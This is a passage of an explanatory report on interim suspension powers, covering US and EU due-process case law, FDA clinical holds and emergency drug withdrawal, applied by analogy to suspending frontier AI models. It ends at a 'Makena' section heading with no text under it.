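# Interim suspension and staged pre-release testing of high-risk technologies, from medicines to frontier AI

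## What a suspension power is, and what fairness the law demands of it

An interim suspension is a temporary order by a public authority to stop selling, supplying or testing a product while the authority finds out whether it is dangerous. Regulators of medicines, food and consumer goods have long held such powers. The first attempts to apply similar powers to artificial intelligence include the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Because the order comes before the danger is established, some suspended products will turn out to be safe, and their makers will have lost sales and reputation needlessly. Much of the law therefore concerns how much an authority must know before it acts and how soon afterwards it must listen to the firm.

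### Testing, suspending, withdrawing and recalling

A regulator can require staged testing before a product is released. A testing stage is a step in development or release that a firm may begin only after showing results from the previous step. A drug maker, for example, must show how a few volunteers tolerated a drug before giving it to hundreds of patients. Approval regulation is stricter, because the firm may not sell the product until a regulator has approved it based on required tests. A regulator can also halt the testing itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can use a clinical hold to delay or suspend a drug trial before the drug is on sale.

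Once a product is on the market, an interim suspension stops further sales for the length of an inquiry, while a permanent withdrawal ends the firm's permission to sell. Neither applies to products that users already have. The authority needs a recall for those, which is an order or agreement to take them back or disable them.

These distinctions apply unevenly to AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. When customers use such a model over the internet, on computers the developer controls, cutting off access has the effect of both a suspension and a recall. Neither is possible for an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, because the downloaded copies stay where they are. For such a model, testing before release is the last point at which a regulator can prevent harm.

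The suspected defect may also be of an unfamiliar kind, such as a jailbreak. This is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. It may unlock a single narrow task or many, and a regulator who hears of a jailbreak has to work out which.

### The features of a suspension power

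Two regimes can both have a power to "suspend" and have little else in common. Nine features describe the differences.

- The trigger is the event or finding that allows the authority to act, such as an injury, a failed test or a criminal charge.
- The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. "Probable cause", the phrase that recurs in the American cases, means reasonable grounds for belief, well short of proof at trial.
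- Who decides may be an agency official, a minister or a court, and sometimes a second body has to agree.
- Notice and reasons determine what the firm learns of the case against it, and when. Its right to be heard, which is the right to know that case and answer it before or soon after the decision, is worth little without them.
- The time limit is the date on which the order lapses unless the authority renews it. Some orders have none.
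- Review covers who can overturn the order, how quickly, and whether it stays in force in the meantime.
- Compensation settles whether anyone pays the firm if the suspicion was wrong.
- Publicity is what the authority tells the public. A warning can damage a firm more than the order it accompanies, and silence can leave users exposed.
- The default rule governs what happens if the regulator's deadline passes without a decision: the firm may proceed, or it must keep waiting. In effect it decides who bears the cost of a slow regulator.

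### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose a regulator needs ten days to find out whether a product has a serious defect. Stopping sales does 5 units of harm a day, counting the losses of the firm and of customers who go without. A real defect would do 50 units of harm a day. Suspending sales for ten days therefore does 50 units of harm, whether or not the product is defective. Leaving the product on sale does no harm if it is sound and 500 units if it is defective, so the expected harm is 500 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of a defect. Suspension does less expected harm when *p* is above 10%.

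The ten days do not affect the threshold, which is the daily loss from the halt divided by the daily harm from the defect: 5/50, or 10%. If the suspected defect were a narrow jailbreak that would do only 10 units of harm a day, the threshold would rise to 50%. When a medicine has no substitute, the loss from a halt includes the harm to patients who go without it, and may exceed the harm that the regulator fears. If it does, no level of suspicion justifies a full halt.

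Although length cancels out, a short halt needs weaker proof than a ban because the halt ends with the regulator knowing whether the product is defective. Suppose the product has 1,000 days of sales ahead of it and *p* is 15%. A ban today costs 5,000 units, with an 85% chance that the whole sum is wasted. A ten-day halt costs 50 units, after which the regulator bans the product if it is defective and releases it if it is sound. This protects the public as well as an immediate ban does, and it saves 4,950 units if the product is sound, for an expected saving of about 4,200. The halt is also better than doing nothing, since it costs 50 units and prevents an expected 75 units of harm. An immediate ban makes sense only when the regulator is so close to certain that ten more days of inquiry would cost more than they are expected to save.

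All this depends on the halt ending when the inquiry does. Suppose the inquiry finishes on day 10 but the order stays in force until day 90 because the firm is waiting for a hearing. If the product is defective, the extra 80 days add no cost, since it would have been off the market anyway. If the product is sound, the halt now costs 450 instead of 50. The expected cost of suspending becomes 450 × (1 − *p*) + 50 × *p*, and setting that equal to 500 × *p* gives a threshold of 50%. Slow review has made the suspicion needed to justify the same order five times as high, and the extra cost falls entirely on firms whose products were sound and on their customers.

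In practice, regulators know neither *p* nor the harm precisely, and harm does not accrue at a constant daily rate. The arithmetic is still useful for reading the case law, because American judges have come to weigh much the same quantities.

### Acting before the hearing in American law

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking anyone's property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Goods, licences and jobs can all count as property. Every suspension must at least provide due process, and free-speech law may further limit any requirement of prior approval for AI models.

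Early case law favoured the government. The firm of Mytinger and Casselberry distributed Nutrilite, a supplement made from plants, vitamins and minerals. One version of its sales booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, claimed that the product cured or greatly helped complaints such as ulcers and asthma. Federal officials found probable cause to believe that the labelling was misleading, though they did not claim that Nutrilite was harmful. Between September and December 1948, the government made eleven seizures and filed eleven lawsuits without first hearing the company. A lower court ordered the government to stop, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Ewing v. Mytinger and Casselberry* (1950). The majority held that where only property is at stake, it is enough for the owner to have a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage", and the company would have both in the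 seizure suits.

The majority conceded that repeated seizures could do irreparable damage to a business. Congress had weighed that damage against the injury to the public and had chosen speed, and letting a court halt the seizures until it had heard the case would undo that choice. The officials' finding also had no effect until the Attorney General agreed to sue, which was a check of sorts inside the government.

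Justice Robert Jackson dissented, pointing to findings that the majority had passed over. The trial judges had found that the government brought many suits in distant parts of the country to harass the company, and that it meant the publicity to hurt the business before any court could try the issues. They also found no emergency, since officials had known about the product for years. Jackson's objection is serious for any suspension power, because an authority can use the interim measure as the punishment if the law promises a hearing only "at some stage". The dispute ended when the company consented to an injunction, which appears in the National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951). The multiple-seizure provision was still in the U.S. Code in March 2026.

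A more exact test came from Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Eldridge had drawn federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the responsible agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter why it believed his disability had ended, and invited him to send more evidence. He replied in writing, and his benefits stopped. A full hearing was available afterwards; Eldridge argued that he was entitled to it first. Powell, writing for the majority, named three factors that decide how much procedure the Constitution requires:

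1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the procedure in use, and how far additional safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost on every factor. A claimant who eventually won would receive full back payment. The decision to stop benefits depended on written medical reports, to which live testimony would add little, and holding hearings for everyone before payments stopped would be costly. The majority upheld the procedure even though more than a year would pass between the end of payments and a final decision, a delay Powell himself called torpid. The procedure still had to give the claimant "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

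Applied to products, the factors weigh both for and against a prior hearing. Laboratory results can be presented in writing as readily as medical reports, which supports a regulator that wants to decide without a hearing. But Eldridge would have recovered all his lost benefits if he had won, while a manufacturer that wins does not recover its lost sales unless another law provides for compensation. An error therefore costs the manufacturer more, which strengthens its case for a prior hearing.

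### How soon the hearing must follow

On 22 June 1976 a harness racehorse called Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. Two days later an official told its trainer, John Barchi, that a test had found a drug in the horse's urine. Under state rules the authorities presumed that the trainer had either given the drug or carelessly let someone else do so. Barchi said he was innocent and two lie-detector tests supported him, but a steward suspended him for 15 days from 10 July.

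In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state with probable cause could impose an "interim suspension" on a racing trainer before any hearing. The word of the state's testing official was enough at that stage, "although untested and not beyond error". The trainer, Barchi, had also had more than two weeks' warning and several chances to give his side to investigators. But the Court still found his suspension unconstitutional, because the statute set no date for a hearing after the suspension began, allowed the racing board another 30 days to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout. A trainer in Barchi's position was as likely as not to serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove anything, and the state offered no reason for wanting the delay.

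Nine years later the justices accepted a wait of up to 90 days. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a small bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month without first giving him a hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after that. The law had provided no hearing at all until 1978, when Congress added one only because a lower court had ruled that the Constitution required it.

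In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure. To judge how long a hearing may be delayed, the Court considered the importance of the private interest and the harm that delay does to it, the government's justification for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken. The last factor mattered most. A grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause to believe that Mallen had committed a felony. The indictment had also done most of the damage to his reputation before he was suspended. And Mallen himself had reason not to want a rushed decision, since an agency forced to rule quickly would presumably resolve its doubts by leaving him suspended. The Court added that suspended officers have no automatic right to present live witnesses; the hearing officer may decide whether they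 are needed.

Three months was tolerable for Mallen because his suspension could last until his criminal case was finally over. A ruling within 90 days could still help him, and an acquittal would have ended the suspension at once. Barchi's 15 days were not tolerable because his suspension would expire before anyone had to hear him, and the only evidence against him came from the authority suspending him. The worked example also shows that a long wait can be justified only when suspicion is strong. By analogy, if a product is halted for ten days on the regulator's own test results, a hearing on day 30 comes too late to help. The analogy is imperfect because neither case concerned a product, and courts may defer more readily when the danger is physical. Courts have still followed this reasoning. The U.S. Supreme Court drew on the Mallen decision in *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), when it allowed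 a state to suspend a tenured public employee without pay and without a prior hearing.

### Hearing first in the European Union

By contrast, Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) guarantees every person a hearing *before* an EU institution or agency takes an individual measure that would affect that person adversely. It also gives people access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrets, and requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. Unlike the American cases, it provides a right to compensation for damage that EU bodies cause in performing their duties.

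The article's wording covers only EU bodies. The Oxford lawyer Paul Craig explains in *The Right to Good Administration* that a general principle of EU law nevertheless requires national authorities to give the same hearing and reasons whenever they act within the scope of EU law. Companies have this right as well as individuals. It does not extend to general rules, and a trader who claimed a hearing over a regulation of the whole banana market lost. By that reasoning, an authority that halts one company's AI model has to hear the company, but a legislature can restrict every model of a certain kind without hearing each company affected.

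The hearing can be modest. The authority must tell the firm what the case is and let it respond, but written observations often suffice, and there is no general right to cross-examine. The duty of care is more demanding. An authority with wide discretion must examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, and explain itself well enough for judges to check that it did. Craig illustrates this duty with a dispute over a Japanese electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich wanted to import free of customs duty. The European Commission consulted experts and refused because European firms, it said, made an equivalent. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge. A regulator who must assess an unfamiliar technology in a few days may find this duty harder to meet than the duty to grant a hearing.

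The clearest guidance on what fairness requires when there is no time to hear a firm first comes from disputes about customs debts. In *Joined Cases C‑129/13 and C‑130/13* (2014), the EU Court of Justice considered whether it was enough for Dutch customs officials to demand payment from two logistics companies and hear them only when they objected. An adviser to the court had taken the view that only an objective of general interest could excuse hearing a party after the decision, according to Agence Europe's *Right to hearing may be invoked at national level*. The case note *CJEU (C-129/13, C-130/13)* (2014) reports the court's holding that a later hearing does not repair the breach if the firm cannot get the measure suspended in the meantime. TaxLive's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in the case Prequ'Italia* summarises the court's later ruling in *Case C-276/16* (2017), which held that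 the firm must be able to ask for suspension but that suspension need not be automatic.

Lifting a safety order during an appeal puts the suspected product back on sale, whereas delaying payment of a customs debt hurts no one. EU judges can suspend a contested measure before the main judgment, under conditions that the EU Court of Justice set out in *United Kingdom v Commission*. The applicant must show that its case looks justified at first sight in fact and law, and that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable damage. The judges then balance the interests on both sides, and public health can weigh heavily against suspension.

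The remaining principle, proportionality, concerns the measure itself, which may go no further than its aim requires. If a warning, or a limit on one use of the product, would remove the danger, a complete halt is unlawful. In the worked example, the authority must look for an option that prevents the 50 units of harm at less than 5 units a day. Proportionality was at issue in the EU Court of Justice's *G.J. Dokter and Others v Minister van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit* (2006), a dispute over foot-and-mouth disease controls. In medicines it appears alongside the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act before the science is settled. Both principles were at issue in the EU General Court's *GE Healthcare v Commission* (2019), which concerned the Commission's suspension of certain contrast agents used in medical imaging, and in the EU Court of Justice's *Acino v Commission*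 (2014), which concerned suspended sales and withdrawn batches of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel.

Precaution lowers the standard of proof, but the conditions set by the legislature still apply. In the Artegodan case, which Lexploria summarises, the judges allowed the Commission wide discretion over medicines where the science was uncertain, but held it to the statutory grounds for suspending or withdrawing a product. The Commission must also act once one of those grounds exists.

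## How American drug trials are staged and halted

American drug law combines staged testing with a power to halt it. The first trial in humans may begin unless the FDA objects within 30 days. The agency can object by telephone, and the firm has no right to a formal hearing before or after it does.

### From the laboratory to phase 3

About one potential drug in a thousand gets from laboratory work to human trials in the United States, and almost nine in ten of those then fail. Before the first human dose, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) must show that it has found a safe starting dose. The FDA used to require animal studies for this, but sponsors may now use computer models or patients' cells instead (Bioprocess Online, 2023). To speed up this stage, the agency has announced a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches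 pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

The sponsor then files an investigational new drug application. It contains the plan for each study, the laboratory results behind it, and a brochure for the trial's doctors on the drug and its risks. The FDA expects more evidence for a very new drug, or one with suspected dangers, than for a familiar one. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), divides the trials that follow into three phases.

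| Phase | People | What it tests | What the sponsor should have at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generally 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug, and its side effects as the dose rises | Enough information to design a sound phase 2 study |
| 2 | Usually no more than several hundred patients with the disease | Whether the drug works, and its common short-term side effects | Preliminary evidence that the drug is effective |
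| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Effectiveness and safety in a larger group | A basis for weighing benefit against risk, and for the instructions to doctors |

The phases may overlap, and a sponsor can file for several at once. It does not need new permission to move from one to the next. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, which introduced the present rules in 1987, notes that once a study has begun, a sponsor can significantly change the study's direction or scope without notifying the agency in advance. The risk that the FDA will halt the trial, or later refuse to approve the drug, deters sponsors from starting phase 3 on thin phase 2 results.

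The rules also protect the sponsor against later changes in the FDA's position. Before committing to phase 3, a sponsor can ask to meet with the FDA to agree on the design of the remaining studies, and the FDA records the agreement in minutes. If the sponsor then runs the studies as agreed, the agency presumes their design is good enough to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise.

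### Thirty days to object

The 30 days start on the date the FDA receives the application, and the agency can clear a trial sooner. If it does nothing in that time, the trial may start.

Two other situations have the opposite default. A sponsor must wait for written authorization before testing a drug on emergency patients who cannot consent, and for approval before selling a drug. The difference makes sense given who is at risk. A phase 1 trial exposes a few dozen people who have agreed to take part and whom doctors watch closely, so a mistaken start does limited harm. Emergency patients have not consented, and a drug on sale may reach millions of people.

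Reviewers are under pressure because the deadline is short and a trial can go ahead unless the agency objects. If a reviewer still has an unanswered question on day 29, the agency must either let the trial start or order a hold. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) that questions tend to arrive at just that point, and that some trials go through several rounds of them and never come off hold. Two senior members of the House health subcommittee raised a similar concern in a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), telling the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, the part of the FDA that handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies, that it should not use holds to gain more time for review.

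Under the biologics centre's staff instructions, the FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023), reviewers should now aim to send their questions by day 21 where resources allow, so that the sponsor has a chance to answer before the deadline.

### The grounds for a hold

A clinical hold on a proposed trial means that nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is already running, the sponsor may not enrol anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA may halt a phase 1 trial if it finds any of the following:

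1. The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
2. The doctors running it lack the necessary scientific training and experience.
3. The brochure for those doctors is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
4. The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
5. The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor has excluded men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring.

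In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can also halt a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It can halt a trial that lacks a rigorous, controlled design on wider grounds, for example because a rival drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk.

The fourth ground makes the FDA's power to halt a trial much stronger. It lets the FDA act when the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk, whereas the first ground requires the FDA to find a risk. Missing information therefore counts against the sponsor. Several examples in the FDA's *IND Application Procedures* fit the fourth ground, such as a drug whose impurities the sponsor has not described well enough, or animal data that do not support the planned dose. Other examples concern the treatment of volunteers, such as a plan to dose everybody at the same time when the drug could cause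 a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

The rules set no standard for how strong the evidence must be. Separate FDA guidance refers to "credible evidence", but only for serious misconduct by a doctor running a trial. In practice, a single case can be enough. In January 2026 the agency halted trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies after a preliminary analysis of one participant's brain tumour, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*.

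### From the telephone call to the restart

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, FDA staff must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. If that fails, the director of the division reviewing the drug decides whether to halt the trial. In the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which handles most medicines, the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018) forbids the director from delegating that decision. Reviewers write recommendations, and a team leader who disagrees with one files a separate review explaining why. No court, minister or outside body has to agree, whereas the Attorney General also had to act in the Nutrilite case and a grand jury in the Mallen case.

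The director can impose a full hold, which halts every trial under an application, or a partial hold, which halts only some trials or parts of a trial. A partial hold lets the agency target the source of the danger, much as the EU principle of proportionality requires, but it can still disrupt a drug's development. Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug* that a partial hold on opakalim in September 2026 stopped a study that some analysts thought necessary for approval.

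The FDA may order a clinical hold by telephone. The biotechnology firm Zafgen received notice orally in October 2015, after a patient died in a trial of its drug beloranib, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA puts clinical hold on Zafgen' beloranib trials* (2015). The caller must identify the studies and briefly give the reason. If the FDA's biologics centre cannot reach a sponsor by telephone, it sends the order in writing and may arrange a call afterwards. Under its instructions, that call is "not intended to be a forum for refuting the hold issues".

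Within 30 days of the order, the FDA must send a letter that explains the hold and the steps the sponsor should take. The sponsor then prepares a "complete response", which must address every issue in the letter but need not resolve them all. The drug centre has 14 days to tell a sponsor that a response is incomplete. Within 30 days of receiving a complete response, the agency must lift, narrow or maintain the hold and explain its decision in writing.

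If the FDA misses this second deadline, the trial stays stopped. A sponsor can begin a new trial if the agency does not respond in time, but it cannot resume a halted one without an answer, so a late response can greatly prolong a hold without delaying a new trial. If officials take the full 30 days to send their letter and another 30 to answer the sponsor's reply, a sponsor that waits for the letter and replies the same day loses two months.

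A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider, but the hold stays in force while any dispute or complaint is pending. The sponsor takes scientific disputes to the reviewing division first and may request a meeting, bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA invite outside experts. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as late replies.

The hold has no expiry date either. If every trial under an application has been on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, after giving the sponsor 30 days to object. After five inactive years, it may propose to terminate the application. The sponsor gets a formal hearing only at termination. The FDA must normally propose the termination in writing, allow 30 days for a reply and, if it rejects the reply, offer a hearing before the termination takes effect. If there is an immediate and substantial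 danger to health, it can terminate the application first and offer the hearing afterwards.

### The hearing that firms asked for in 1987

Firms asked for much more protection when the FDA wrote these rules. One commenter complained that the promise to "attempt to discuss" a problem could mean anything from a casual telephone call to a formal meeting. That commenter wanted 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, longer notice of any other kind, and a right to speak to the responsible official before the hold began. Another accepted that a safety hold might have to take effect at once, but argued that every other hold should wait until the sponsor had used up all its appeals, including a formal hearing.

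The FDA refused, mainly because of the 30-day rule. Reviewers had little time to decide whether a trial should begin, and sponsors could change a trial in progress without warning them, so the agency needed a quick and informal way to intervene. It also declined to promise a fixed period of notice, because the right amount would depend on how imminent the danger was and which officials and company staff were available.

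The 30-day limit is a good argument against requiring a hearing before a new trial is halted, because the limit would usually expire first and the trial would begin by default. But urgency cannot explain why the sponsor gets no hearing afterwards, when the trial has stopped and nobody is taking the drug. In the case of the racehorse trainer Barchi, the Supreme Court objected to a suspension that could run its course before any hearing. Unlike Barchi, a drug sponsor gets written reasons and a deadline by which its response must be answered. It is also not yet allowed to sell the drug, so it loses time and investment rather than current sales. Even so, the official who imposed the hold is usually the one who decides whether to lift it.

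Firms also objected to holds for poor trial design. Some argued that Congress had not empowered the FDA to stop a trial merely because it disliked the science. The agency replied that a trial that could never support approval exposes its participants to risk for nothing. It said it had chosen the words "clearly deficient" to place a heavy burden on its own staff. It left the design of phase 1 trials to sponsors to avoid impeding early research.

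Firms won some smaller points. The final rules require the FDA to give a brief reason when it imposes a hold and to say which studies the hold covers, and they allow officials to lift a hold by telephone. But they give the FDA 30 days to provide a written explanation, rather than the 15 it had proposed. The agency also dropped a formal appeals process that had been available for more than a year, because sponsors had rarely used it successfully.

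### How often the FDA uses holds, and for how long

Most new trials start on time. In fiscal year 2013 the drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the 30 days. More than half of the held trials became active within a year. The most common reason for a hold was a problem with drug manufacture and quality, followed by clinical concerns and toxicology. The hold rate was similar for companies and academic researchers, and for rare and common diseases.

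The drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, according to figures obtained by Pink Sheet, up from 234 in 2018 and the most in 12 years. Of these, 259 were full and 121 partial. The counts do not show whether the agency had become stricter, because they do not account for the number of trials in each year.

CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reported an analysis of four years of holds, which found that they disproportionately affected cell and gene therapies. The number of holds fell, however, from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022. The congressional letter cited an estimate that the biologics centre now generated 90% of all FDA holds. That cannot be right if Pink Sheet's figures are correct, because they show that the centre imposed 115 holds in 2022, less than a quarter of the combined total.

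The share of biologics applications on hold also fell, from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% in the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to a conference talk by Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER*, 2024). Joneckis credited earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures and better staff training. If this is right, talking with sponsors sooner could have prevented many of the earlier holds, as the members of Congress had suspected. These figures do not measure whether reviewers also let more dangerous trials through.

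The length of holds is harder to determine, because researchers mostly have to rely on the ones that companies announce. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) found 39 public holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. The 29 toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven manufacturing holds took 108. Small and medium-sized biotechnology firms lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold; the median for large companies was zero. Companies also announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies between January 2020 and December 2022, most often after a patient died or suffered another adverse event. The FDA lifted about 80% of them, after an average of 6.2 months.

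Toxicity is the main reason for the announced cancer holds, whereas manufacturing was the most common problem among first applications in 2013. This is probably partly because a drug cannot injure trial participants before the trial starts. Companies may also find it easier to keep quiet about a paperwork problem than about a death. The 39 holds announced in six years are a small and unrepresentative part of a total that runs to hundreds a year, and the typical length of a hold remains uncertain.

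### What the public learns

In July 2016 Juno Therapeutics announced that the FDA had halted its phase 2 trial of JCAR015, an immunotherapy for leukaemia. Juno had enrolled 20 of a planned 90 patients, and three had died unexpectedly from swelling of the brain. The company blamed a second preparatory drug, which it had added partway through the trial. The FDA lifted the hold three days later and did not explain why.

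*The FDA, Juno Therapeutics, and the ethical imperative of transparency*, a 2016 *BMJ* article, used the case to criticise the FDA's silence. The agency treats even the existence of an investigational application as confidential commercial information and does not routinely comment on holds. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether it agreed with Juno's explanation, or whether anyone had properly examined the change of plan. The article called for prompt disclosure of holds and their details so that other researchers could learn from them.

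For now, the company decides most of what the public hears about a hold. In *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, advises sponsors to plan how to inform ethics committees, trial sites, participants and business partners. It also tells them to treat a hold as "material non-public information" under securities law, so a listed company may have to disclose it to investors. A private company has no public shareholders to inform, so its holds are more likely to stay unknown.

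Complete response letters, in which the FDA tells a firm that it cannot approve a drug in its present form, provide good evidence that firms leave out bad news when they are the only source. In July 2025 the FDA cited its own researchers' finding that firms announcing such a rejection had omitted 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had called for a new trial, firms failed to mention it about 40% of the time. The agency published more than 200 of the letters that day, but Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all of them concerned drugs it had since approved and most were already public.

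The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It promised to publish future ones soon after sending them, with trade secrets removed and company names left in. The law firm Arnold & Porter objected that the agency was breaking its own regulations, which bar it from revealing before approval that an application exists. The firm's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) also warned that readers could misjudge a company from a redacted mention of manufacturing problems, and that some redactions had missed confidential material.

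Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the FDA paused prompt release of complete response letters in April 2026, after a petition from another law firm, Covington & Burling. The disclosures still appeared to be on pause in November, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency plans a new rule that would let it publish the letters on its own initiative. That might answer the legal objection, but the programme has only covered decisions on whether a drug may be sold, not letters explaining clinical holds. People who might volunteer for a halted trial therefore still depend mainly on the sponsor's account.

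## Taking an approved medicine off the American market

An FDA official can halt a drug trial by telephone. But once the agency has approved a drug, it normally has to offer the maker a hearing before ending sales, and the drug stays on the market until the process is over. The one exception is for emergencies, and only the Secretary of Health and Human Services may use it. The FDA often avoids both routes by asking the maker to stop selling the drug.

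### The ordinary route and the emergency route

eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* requires the FDA to propose withdrawal if it finds that a drug is unsafe, that substantial evidence of its effectiveness is lacking, or that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. For some other faults, such as poor record-keeping or inadequate manufacturing, the agency may choose whether to act. Either way, it notifies the maker and offers a hearing before making a final decision. Delay hurts the sponsor of a trial on clinical hold, but here it benefits the maker, which goes on selling the drug in the meantime.

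Congress added the emergency route in 1962. Under section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also cited as 21 U.S.C. 355(e), the Secretary may suspend an approval immediately if the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must then promptly notify the maker and offer an expedited hearing. Neither the statute nor the FDA's rule sets a deadline for the hearing.

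Under the FDA's definition in eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions*, an imminent hazard exists when the evidence shows a threat to health that should be corrected immediately to prevent injury and should not continue while a hearing takes place. The injury need not have happened yet. Officials consider how many injuries to expect and how serious and lasting they would be.

The Secretary cannot delegate the power, even to the head of the FDA. A 1962 Senate Judiciary Committee report, quoted in the judge's footnotes in *Forsham v. Califano*, suggests why. It reserved the power for an exceptional emergency that the Secretary could not correct by other means. Requiring a cabinet member to decide makes casual use unlikely, but that person must then master the evidence while running a large department and take the political blame for a mistake. Suspending the original drug also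 suspends its generics, the cheaper copies. The rule for generics is also looser, because the regulations in the eCFR let the FDA itself suspend one during withdrawal proceedings if it considers continued sale too risky.

### Phenformin

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. The following April a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to declare an imminent hazard. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May 1977, held a public hearing on the petition a week later, and sent Califano two reports. He suspended the drug on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

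The FDA estimated that phenformin caused 0.125 to 2 deaths a year for every 1,000 users, or 4 to 60 deaths a month. These figures imply roughly 370,000 users. Ordinary proceedings could take another six to twelve months, during which 10 to 700 people might die. Even the lowest estimated death rate was five times that of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients when properly used. Norway and Canada had already stopped marketing phenformin, and diabetes clinics in several major American hospitals had stopped using it.

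Califano weighed five things:

1. how severe the harm could be while ordinary proceedings ran their course;
2. how likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime;
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug, given the other treatments available;
4. how likely the ordinary proceedings were to end in withdrawal;
5. whether some other measure could protect the public.

These quantities are close to those in the earlier worked example, except that the likelihood of eventual withdrawal replaces the probability of a defect. Looking for another measure is a test of proportionality.

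Califano allowed 90 days for general sales to end so that patients could change treatment, and he planned a limited supply for the few people for whom the benefit outweighed the risk. At the FDA's estimated death rate, 90 days of unchanged use would have meant 12 to 180 deaths, though use presumably fell as patients switched.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to stop the suspension. They argued that "imminent" meant a crisis, and that there could be no crisis when much of the data had long been available. In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Corcoran rejected this argument. He borrowed a test from pesticide law, under which a danger is imminent if it is substantially likely to cause serious harm before ordinary proceedings could realistically finish. On this reading, slower ordinary proceedings widen the emergency power, because more harm can occur before they end.

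The plaintiffs also said that better labelling might be enough and that other drugs might be as dangerous. Corcoran replied that Califano could reasonably doubt that labels would work fast enough, and could start with one drug. It did not matter that respectable scientists disagreed, since the court asked only whether there was a rational connection between the evidence and the decision. The statute plainly allowed suspension before a hearing, and seven of the thirteen plaintiffs had already testified at the public hearing in May or sent comments to it. Corcoran also rejected the objection that the 90-day delay made the order unlawful, because under the statute the Secretary "may" suspend a drug immediately but does not have to.

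The harm to patients who would lose the drug troubled the judge most, but he thought the deaths it might cause outweighed that harm. He refused an injunction on 21 October, two days before general sales had to end. He also refused to decide the whole case for the government because the parties still disagreed about the facts. No Secretary had used the power before phenformin, and none appears to have used it since.

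### Makena

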